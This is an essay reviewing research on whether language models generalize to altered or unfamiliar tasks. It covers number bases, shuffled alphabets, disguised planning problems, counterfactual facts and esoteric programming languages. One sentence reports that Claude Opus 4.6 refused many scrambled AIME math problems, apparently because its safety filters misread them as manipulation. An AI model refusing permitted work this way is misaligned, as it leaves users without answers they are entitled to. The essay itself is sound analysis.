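Human memory offers a looser parallel to the reversal curse. Most people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people recalled sequences less well in reverse. But they say they know of no effect in humans as stark as the one in their models. Reciting a list backwards is also a different task from naming the person who fits a description, so the parallel explains little by itself.

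### Whether people lack only time

Wu and colleagues accept that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to answer quickly. They reply that people can adapt and may need only time to reason and revise. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test people on their tasks. They also think human behavior is largely irrelevant, because a good general system should cope with the altered rules whether or not people do.

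The Wason results only partly support Wu and colleagues' hypothesis. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, people who took longer were more accurate. But the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance with realistic rules and stayed near chance with arbitrary ones. Time helped least on the unfamiliar version, where its effect matters most to the hypothesis.

If people's mistakes are excused because they do better with extra time, models should get extra time too. The nearest equivalent for a language model is writing out intermediate steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured how much this changes belief bias. On their scale, a model scores 0 if its judgments of validity don't depend on whether the conclusion is believable, and 1 if it judges by believability alone.

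| Model | Bias when answering at once | Bias after writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Both models recognized only 61% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions when they answered immediately, but about 93% when they wrote out steps first. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not retrain the models between the two conditions, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to judge these arguments.

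Wu and colleagues allowed for this by running their tests with and without a prompt to think step by step, and the gaps remained. They also gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition in each base. This narrowed the gap but left a substantial one in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement was leveling off by the sixteenth example. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 did worse on the altered tasks even when it had a fair chance to show what it knew. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models, because of how developers train them.

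### Whether a cure by more data concedes the point

The most serious objection to the training explanation is that it may amount to admitting that models memorize. Someone who understands addition doesn't need a separate course for every number base. If a model needs separate data for bases 9, 11 and 12, it lacks what people mean by abstraction, and calling the problem a gap in the data only renames it.

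Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, raise this objection to MLC. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. It could learn instructions such as "repeat three times" for any number from two to eight, the range covered in training, but not for one or nine. They then trained a new network on rules with shorter and longer outputs, but none with outputs of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

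The gap at four is hard to explain away. The network may have failed at nine only because it was unfamiliar with such long answers, but four is in the middle of its range. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would fill the gap easily, though they haven't tested anyone.

They also found failures within the test language itself when they tried 100 new phrases with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes wrong on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one type of phrase, it did much worse when the word it had been shown only in isolation stood for yellow. The choice of color should make no difference to a system that has learned the rule.

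Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, suspect that the network memorized combinations of operations. Of the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni set aside to check the network's progress, 179 use a combination that also occurs in training, if we ignore which word names which operation. The criticism doesn't extend to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept the language used in that comparison out of training under any relabeling.

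A defender of the training explanation can reply that "separate data for every variant" is an exaggeration. The MLC network handled new vocabularies and new sets of rules without any change to its weights. For Lake and Baroni's rule for "*x* twice", it learned to treat the word *x* as a variable, at least much of the time, but not the number of repetitions. This looks like limited abstraction. The network is also a poor stand-in for a language model, since it was trained only on these puzzles. But Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, which had much broader training, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task.

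People also need training, and Lake and Baroni observe that mastering mathematics, logic and programming takes years of education. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that logical reasoning may be a matter of degree that depends on environment and education, and that models might benefit from the equivalent of formal schooling. This reply works only if the training transfers to new tasks. A pupil who has learned to add in bases 2 and 8 should need little help with base 9. If a model needed separate training for base 9, it would still be open to the objection that it memorizes.

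Some critics don't rule out that training could work. Woydt and colleagues think a network needs to be able to form a rule, check it against the examples and correct it, and they see the training of reasoning models as an important step toward this. Goodale and Mascarenhas, like Fodor and Pylyshyn before them, also want an explanation of why minds are systematic. Such an explanation matters for a theory of the mind, but it doesn't help us predict what a model will get wrong.

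### Where the two positions make different predictions

If the training explanation is only that each variant needs its own data, it predicts the same results as a lack of abstraction. The two explanations predict different results only if the first includes the stronger claim that varied practice gives a model rules it can use elsewhere, so the table below assumes that claim. The table's last question is the hardest to answer for commercial models, because their developers rarely disclose the training data, but researchers can avoid this problem by inventing new variants after a model's release.

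| Question | If models lack abstraction | If the training or the tests are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Does a repair carry over to variants that the model never trained on? | Only to close relatives of the new training material. Practice in base 9 does little for base 11. | Yes, if the practice is varied enough. Practice in several bases also helps in the others. |
| Does more reasoning time close the gap? | It may narrow the gap, but a clear difference remains or returns on longer problems. | Yes, where the model has the rule and lacked room to apply it. It can't supply knowledge that training never gave the model. |
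| Do new models improve on variants that nobody targeted? | Very little. The gains are mostly on published tests and problems like them. | Yes, and the gap between the default task and the new variant shrinks. |

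## Familiar tasks under altered rules: the original experiments

Both sides of this dispute cite the experiments that Wu and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The scores apply only to the models of that year, but a drop in scores is equally hard to interpret for any model.

### How the test works

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. The output also depends on a set of conditions *w*, which they call a *world*:

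y = f_w(x)

When the task is addition, *f* is the operation of adding, *x* is a pair of numbers and *w* is the number base. An ordinary test gives the model a new *x* in the usual world. Wu and colleagues instead change *w* and describe the new world in the prompt. A model that has learned *f* in a general form should do about as well in either world if the two are equally hard.

The sum 27 + 62 has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In base 10, the right column is 7 + 2 = 9 and the left column is 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. The right column still adds up to nine, but now we write 0 and carry 1. The left column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. We can check this by converting to base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56. Their sum is 81, or nine times nine,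 which is written as 100 in base 9.

Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. They left out sums such as 12 + 13, which is 25 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction about the base would get every altered sum wrong.

The comprehension check is a much simpler task *g* whose answers also depend on the world. For addition, the model has to name the next number. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require a carry, and the other half used numbers ending in 0, which don't.

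A model that treated base 9 as base 10 would still get the second half of the comprehension check right and score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so they may have ignored the base. Both got less than 3% of the base-9 sums right. Wu and colleagues think that gaps this large suggest a narrow procedure even when the comprehension score is low. But ignoring the base would also produce a score near zero on the sums, so these two results are weak evidence. GPT-4 scored 90% on the check, which makes its failures at addition more informative.

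### GPT-4's scores

The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on the comprehension check for the altered version.

| Task and alteration | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding a card in the game SET, with one rule changed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
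| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Locating objects in a room, with east and west swapped | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Logical deduction, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The programming task used an invented language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. The item numbered 4 in "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 usually got short checks like this right, but it failed on about three quarters of the full programs.

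GPT-4's score of 53.6% on the altered chess task could easily be luck, since there were only 400 openings and half were legal, so a model could score 50% by guessing. But GPT-4 was not just following the usual rules. Wu and colleagues chose openings that were legal from one starting position and illegal from the other, so GPT-4 would have scored about 12% if it had ignored the swap and judged as it did in ordinary chess. It could say where the knights and bishops stood, but it could not work out which moves were possible from there.

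In the room task, GPT-4 had to state the new coordinates for each compass direction and, in the same answer, give coordinates for three objects based on their directions. It stated the directions' coordinates correctly every time but then misplaced at least one object in 77 of the 100 rooms, so a misunderstood instruction can't explain the errors.

Writing out steps usually helped. It raised GPT-4's score on the altered SET game from 21% to 61%, but its score in base 8 fell from 82.3% to 60.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such declines. A request for steps may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one, or the model may have memorized answers that it can't derive.

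### Signs of a more general ability

GPT-4 would have scored zero in base 9 if it had always added in base 10. Its 38.6% therefore shows that it sometimes adapted to the new base, but not how. It may have learned the general rule and applied it inconsistently, or picked up a separate, unreliable method from the base-9 arithmetic in its training data. It could also have converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the answer back.

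The experiment with worked examples is better evidence of a general ability. Each example in the prompt worked through the addition column by column, including the carries. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on new sums.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
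| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4's weights did not change between these tests. Sixteen examples contain at most 32 columns, and base 9 has 45 possible pairs of digits, so GPT-4 could not have copied every column from the prompt. It must have applied the method to pairs it had not been shown. This is hard to reconcile with the view that it could only repeat stored answers.

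However, GPT-4 still made mistakes on 11.6% of the base-9 sums and only 0.1% of the base-10 sums. A person who had understood the examples would presumably err at similar rates in both. Giving GPT-4 one example also made it worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters these bases use as extra digits are the cause.

Wu and colleagues also found that scores on the default and altered versions of a task tend to rise and fall together. GPT-4 did worse on longer sums in every base, and the models that were better at a default task were usually better at its variants. They take this as a sign that some reasoning carries over, and as a reason not to dismiss ordinary benchmarks. This evidence is weak, because a longer sum is harder by almost any method, general or narrow.

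One exception is the room task, where PaLM-2 did worse than GPT-4 in the default world (84% against 98%) but far better with east and west swapped (80% against 23%).

Longer sums are more useful for comparing the bases. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10, 14.6% in base 9 and 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization. GPT-4 more plausibly has a well-practiced procedure for base 10, since it can't have stored the answers for all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

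If GPT-4 made errors at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy on four-digit numbers would be roughly the square of its accuracy on two-digit numbers. This predicts 15% in base 9, which is almost exactly the real score, but 55% in base 16, which is six times the real score. Some of GPT-4's success with two-digit numbers in base 16 evidently did not extend to longer ones. It may have memorized some of the short sums, since programmers often write two-digit numbers in base 16.

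### Whether the altered tasks are equally hard

Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. These differences seem too small to explain a 60-point drop, but the differences are larger in other tasks.

In SET, each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if, on each of these attributes, they are all the same or all different. GPT-4 saw two cards and had to pick the third from the board. Under the ordinary rules, any two cards determine the third, so a player can work out the answer without looking at the board. Under the altered rule, exactly two of the three cards must share a number. Either of two cards could then complete the pair, and the player has to check which one is on the board. This adds a search, and GPT-4 was bad at searching. Even under the ordinary rules, its score fell from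 100% to 24% when it had to find two cards instead of one. Its fall to 61% under the altered rule is therefore poor evidence that it lacked the general rule.

Sometimes a task's difficulty depends on how the solver represents it. Wu and colleagues asked for a particular note of a famous melody, either in C major or in another key. A musician who remembers the tune as steps of a scale can find the note equally easily in any key, but one who remembers it only in C major has to find the note there and then shift it. GPT-4 scored 64.3% in C major and 44.9% in other keys. A critic could say that the other keys require an extra step, but Wu and colleagues reply that needing this step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. We can't fully settle whether two tasks are equally hard without knowing what the solver has learned, which the test was supposed to find out.

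Comparing two altered versions with each other avoids much of this problem. In the default room task, north is up and the vertical coordinate increases downward, as in most image software. Swapping north and south reverses one axis, and swapping east and west reverses the other, so the two changes should be equally hard for anyone following the stated rule. GPT-4 scored 71% on the first and 23% on the second. The first swap produces the layout of an ordinary graph, which many plotting programs use. Similarly, if the size of the base determined how hard addition was, GPT-4's score in base 9 should fall between its scores in bases 8 and 10, but it was lower than both. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that familiarity mattered, but they don't show that GPT-4 had no general ability.

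An alteration can also be too easy to get around. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, for example turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones. A model could change the words back and solve the familiar problem. They suggest this is a reason GPT-4 scored relatively high, at 82.7%. To prevent a similar workaround in the drawing task, which asked for objects upside down or on their side, they banned the commands that rotate a finished picture.

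Wu and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so they could not use human performance to check how difficult the tasks were. Researchers studying analogies between strings of letters did give their tasks to people.

### The dispute over letter strings

The dispute over shuffled alphabets began with letter-string problems that used the ordinary alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave these problems to GPT-3 and 57 UCLA students. GPT-3 did better overall. Both did worse when a problem required further generalizations, such as applying a change in single letters to numbers or doubled letters. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so.

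*Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) objected that the internet contains many letter-string problems. Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet and changed the relevant step from one letter to two, then tested GPT-3 and 121 students. The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem. Its scores held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, which require no letters beyond those already in the string.

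Hodel and West showed their problems to Webb before they tested any people, and he expected people to find them much harder too. The students' scores count against that prediction. However, Hodel and West were lenient in checking whether GPT-3 understood the changes. They accepted that it could process them because it usually kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on milder versions.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. They also altered *digit matrices*, another type of problem from the original study, in which the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. One version moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner, and another replaced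 the digits with symbols.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, average over all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with three generalizations | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

On the simplest letter strings, people's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets while the models' accuracy dropped. On the hardest ones, people and models did badly with every alphabet, including the normal one. On the digit matrices, GPT-4's accuracy barely fell when symbols replaced the digits, as we would expect if the model had abstracted the pattern, but fell 33 points when the blank moved.

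Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabets mainly test counting, because GPT-4 matched people once it could run code to find the letters' positions. Without code, it solved only 21.7% of the problems. The published 2025 version of their reply adds two controls. GPT-4 scored only 22.5% when it had access to code but was told not to run any. Asking GPT-4 without code access to reason step by step helped somewhat, but it still scored well below both people and GPT-4 running code. These controls largely rule out the possibility that written reasoning, rather than the code, produced the improvement.

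Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The letters were never more than two places apart, and GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. To rule out leaked answers, they repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet, and the version with code did just as well.

### Whether counting explains the failures

Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for failures on the problems that Hodel and West devised, where the solver has to notice a jump of two places. The first version of the reply, from 2024, breaks down GPT-4's results by type of problem when it could use code. GPT-4 solved 19 of the 20 problems in which the last letter moves forward, but failed on nine of the ten in which it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. In those nine, it assumed that the next letter was right without using code to measure the gap, whereas it did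 use code in the one it solved. This supports the counting explanation, though we would also expect a model that had learned the usual form of the problem to assume a gap of one.

The version with code still solved only 70 of the 120 problems. It solved none of the 20 that required correcting an out-of-place letter and 6 of the 20 that required sorting. Many of these errors followed another rule that fits the example. Suppose "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. People often make such errors too, so the errors show only that GPT-4 often missed the more abstract analogy, not that it failed to find any.

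Counting is a weaker explanation for Lewis and Mitchell's results. Many of their simplest problems require only the next or previous letter, and the models were generally good at naming these in the comprehension check. Counting letters also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse when the blank in a digit matrix moved. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine test cases, so it had apparently understood the format.

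Researchers also disagree about what the code shows. GPT-4 turned letters into numbered positions, which converted an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Wu and colleagues would regard a similar conversion in their logic or drawing tasks as a shortcut around the test. Webb and colleagues point out that people solve new problems by relating them to ones they know, and that this is the basic purpose of analogy. They have a good case here, because GPT-4 chose the conversion and wrote the code without being told to. A model that can do this reliably has a useful kind of generality, even if its procedure is narrow.

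*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models can transfer analogies to new domains as conflicting. Part of the conflict disappears if we separate whether models can reason by analogy from how robustly they do it. Webb and colleagues argue more persuasively than their critics that GPT-4's failures with shuffled alphabets don't prove it can't reason by analogy. The critics have a stronger case about robustness, since small changes that hardly affected people greatly reduced the models' scores. They also have a stronger case about the original claim, which concerned GPT-3 working without tools. GPT-4 later succeeded by using code, but Webb and colleagues did not show that GPT-3 could do the same.

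## Altered and unfamiliar tasks with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiments on reasoning models. The closest study, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), includes sums in bases 8 and 16, but it breaks each sum into components, such as the base, the numbers and the operation. To judge whether the gap has closed, we have to rely on other tests that alter something familiar or replace it with something rare.

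### Planning with the names removed

Kambhampati's renamed Blocks World problems, on which GPT-4 did so badly, are known as *Mystery Blocksworld*. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) made this kind of test much harder. A commonly used set of Blocks World problems has at most 5 blocks, whereas the paper's problems had up to 477. The researchers created 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocks World, the box-pushing game Sokoban and truck deliveries. Each problem had a version with ordinary names and a version that replaced them with random strings. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

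| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved none of the disguised problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of them as the best planning program, which names don't affect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse when the problems were disguised, but that may be partly chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved slightly more Blocks World problems with random strings than with ordinary names (39 of 45 against 35), a difference that is probably also due to chance.

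Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the disguise, it regularly recognized four of the eight types of problem, including Blocks World and Sokoban, from their structure, so it could have used whatever it had learned about those puzzles in training. But with the disguise it solved seven fewer problems both on the four types it recognized (97, down from 104) and on the four it did not (134, down from 141). If recognition had been the main reason its scores held up, the drop on the unrecognized types should have been much larger.

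Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on problems with disguised names, even when its score barely changed. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept finding near-optimal plans when Blocks World was disguised as an abstract problem about graphs.

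Other models remain more sensitive to names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocks World problems without changing the solutions. The model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original terms and 40.0% with every term renamed. It always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from actions that were badly written or impossible at that point in the plan. This looks more like trouble keeping track of unfamiliar words than an inability to plan, although a system that had fully separated the rules from their names would have neither problem.

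### New numbers, new names and scrambled text

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to school mathematics by turning 100 word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one set of problems to the next and were generally lower than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

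Much of that variation could be chance. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on a set of *n* problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a model whose ability never changed would score from about 84% to 96% on most sets. A consistent drop is harder to explain by chance, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) objects that when a model fails after a problem's numbers change, we can't tell whether the reasoning or the calculation went wrong.

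Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) handled both problems more carefully in *MemoReason*. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten fictional versions of each article, replacing the names and changing the numbers to similar ones. For example, a question about the Apollo program became the same question about a fictitious program. This gave them 12,000 altered questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

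All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, dropped only slightly in accuracy, from 95.67% to 92.30%, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Tighidet and colleagues also varied how much a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasoned before answering. More reasoning did not narrow the gap, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest.

Recalling answers from the real articles mostly does not explain why familiar names help. When models failed a reasoning question about an invented article, they gave the real article's answer in only 1% to 3% of cases. Familiar names must help in some less direct way, perhaps because a model can keep track of "Neil Armstrong" more easily than of an unfamiliar name. That would be a real weakness, but people might share it when reading about strangers.

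Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of problems from two years of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, without changing the problems themselves. They applied 13 transformations, including reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, and writing the text back and forth across a grid. Where a transformation needed explaining, they described it in the prompt and told the model to restore the problem before solving it.

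GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open-weight models did much worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but this is almost no evidence about its mathematical ability because the loss came mainly from refusals to answer. Its safety filters may have misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

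In one grid, the text runs horizontally, left to right along the first line, right to left along the second, and so on. In another, it runs vertically, down the first column and up the next. A person could undo either with a pencil. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal grid and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. The mathematics is identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text. Models read words in chunks, and the vertical grid breaks up every chunk. Golikov and colleagues take the open models' results as a sign that their reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Some of the loss could also come from the token limit, because the models had to fit both the unscrambling and the solution into 32,000 tokens, and any longer answer counted as wrong.

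### Facts that contradict what a model knows

Unlike scrambled text and invented names, arithmetic in base 9 and a table that gives the wrong capital for a country conflict with what a model has learned. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) took a football database, kept the real names and changed facts such as players' birth dates and clubs' home countries. They asked models the same 214 questions about the original and altered databases, and told them in the prompt to use only the tables provided.

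The easiest questions required a single value from one table. Harder ones required linking tables, for example to find the continent of the country a player represents. The hardest also required steps such as finding a player's last transfer before a certain date. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy was the same on both databases for the easiest questions, but on the altered database it was 10.13 points lower for the linking questions and 18.92 points lower for the hardest. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder.

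Their full results don't support a pattern this consistent, because GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both stages. Qwen3.5-9B's gap rose from 1.6 to 20.3 points, then fell to 10.8. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell from about 6 points on the linking questions to about 5 on the hardest ones. Wang and Liu point out that weak models have less accuracy to lose on hard questions, but that doesn't explain Gemini's result, since it answered almost 95% of the hardest original questions correctly. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap of 18.92 points is also a difference of only 14 questions out of 74.

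*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on logic problems whose content either agreed or clashed with common knowledge. Average accuracy was 72% when it agreed and 58% when it clashed. Adding steps to a chain of implications did not widen this gap. But some forms of argument that involve negation had gaps of more than 30 points, so the type of step may matter more than the number of steps.

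Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap to 7 points by asking each model to say whether the conclusion was believable before judging whether it followed. This question taught the models no new logic, so part of their original failure came from not setting their knowledge aside. Wang and Liu asked for a short answer and explanation without telling their models to reason step by step, so those models may also have had some ability they didn't use.

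These results may differ from those of *MemoReason*, where models hardly ever gave the real-world answer, because Wang and Liu's tables mix real and invented details. Such a mix can lead a model to fill in what it learned in training about the real ones. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers in an article, accuracy kept falling until about half were invented, then partly recovered. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they haven't yet measured how often the wrong answers match the original facts.

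Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written steps, the models repeated the familiar fact instead of applying the new premise. But all these tests change facts more than methods, and a model that ignores a false birth date may still have a general way of calculating someone's age.

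### Five unusual programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can apply familiar methods in an almost entirely unfamiliar setting. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, and asked five models to solve them in *esoteric languages*. People invent these languages as jokes or intellectual exercises and almost never use them for real work, so model developers have little reason to train on them. In principle, any problem solvable in Python can also be solved in each of these languages.

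Brainfuck, the best known, has eight commands. They move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a loop. The following program prints the letter A by calculating its character code, 65, as 8 × 8 + 1:

`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, so a program looks blank. Shakespeare programs are written as plays, and Unlambda programs consist entirely of functions applied to other functions.

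The prompt included the documentation for the language. A solution counted only if it produced exactly the right output in all six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the best result by any model in each language and the number of public code repositories on GitHub tagged with that language.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
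| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 11.2%, by solving nine problems in Befunge-98, with up to five attempts and error messages between them. All nine were among the easiest 20 problems. No model solved any of the other 60 in any esoteric language.

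Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which could easily be chance. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9. But a person who can add in base 10 has to change only one step to add in base 9, while three short Brainfuck programs don't show how to build a sorting routine out of additions and loops.

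### Whether the languages are simply hard

Sharma and Chopra present the 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 as a measure of how poorly models generalize beyond their training. But they also describe their benchmark as "hard for LLMs by construction", partly because the languages are rare. The more important reason, they say, is that the languages are deliberately awkward, so expressing an algorithm in them would be hard for a model even with the full documentation.

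The difficulty of Brainfuck is a serious confound. A good Python programmer would also need a long time to sort a list in it, and that wouldn't mean she had only memorized Python. The models' perfect scores in Python show that they know suitable algorithms, but translating these into Brainfuck may be too hard for a failure to count against their general ability.

In the table, the models do not consistently do better in the more common languages. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98 but the lowest score, and Brainfuck has over 20 times as many as Befunge-98 but a lower score. The design of a language seems to matter at least as much as how common it is, though GitHub tags are a crude measure of training data and five languages are too few to settle the matter.

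The errors give the rarity explanation some support. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but often gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts broke the language's basic rules and didn't run. For Whitespace, it often included visible characters. The documentation gives these rules, and a careful reader could follow them without practice.

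To separate the two causes, we would need a language as awkward as Brainfuck but very common, or one as convenient as Python but new. Wu and colleagues' ThonPy, which differs from Python only in how it numbers lists, is close to the second. Sharma and Chopra also mention earlier tests with rare languages derived from Python. With one of these languages, Pyth, examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The models evidently made more use of examples when the new language resembled one they knew, though such a language may also be easier.

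### Programs that write the unfamiliar code

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got different results in a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly, and tested *coding agents*, which are models with software that lets them edit files and run commands. An agent worked through all 80 problems in a language, could run its programs any number of times, and had three chances to submit each solution. It could also keep useful code from one problem to the next.

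The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column gives each agent's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming that keeps adding new problems so that models can't have seen the answers.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
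| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 41.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 83.9 |

GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem in the first study but solved every one in the second, so it was able to learn the language. It failed at first because it had no way to try things out and correct its mistakes. Interpreting that failure as an inability to learn would be what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.

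The results also support critics of benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same score on LiveCodeBench, which did not predict that Kimi would do worse in Brainfuck. Using new problems keeps leaked answers from inflating scores, but a model can still do well with methods that work only in familiar languages. Part of Kimi's deficit may come from weaker tool use, since the esoteric test requires the agent to manage a long working session as well as an odd language.

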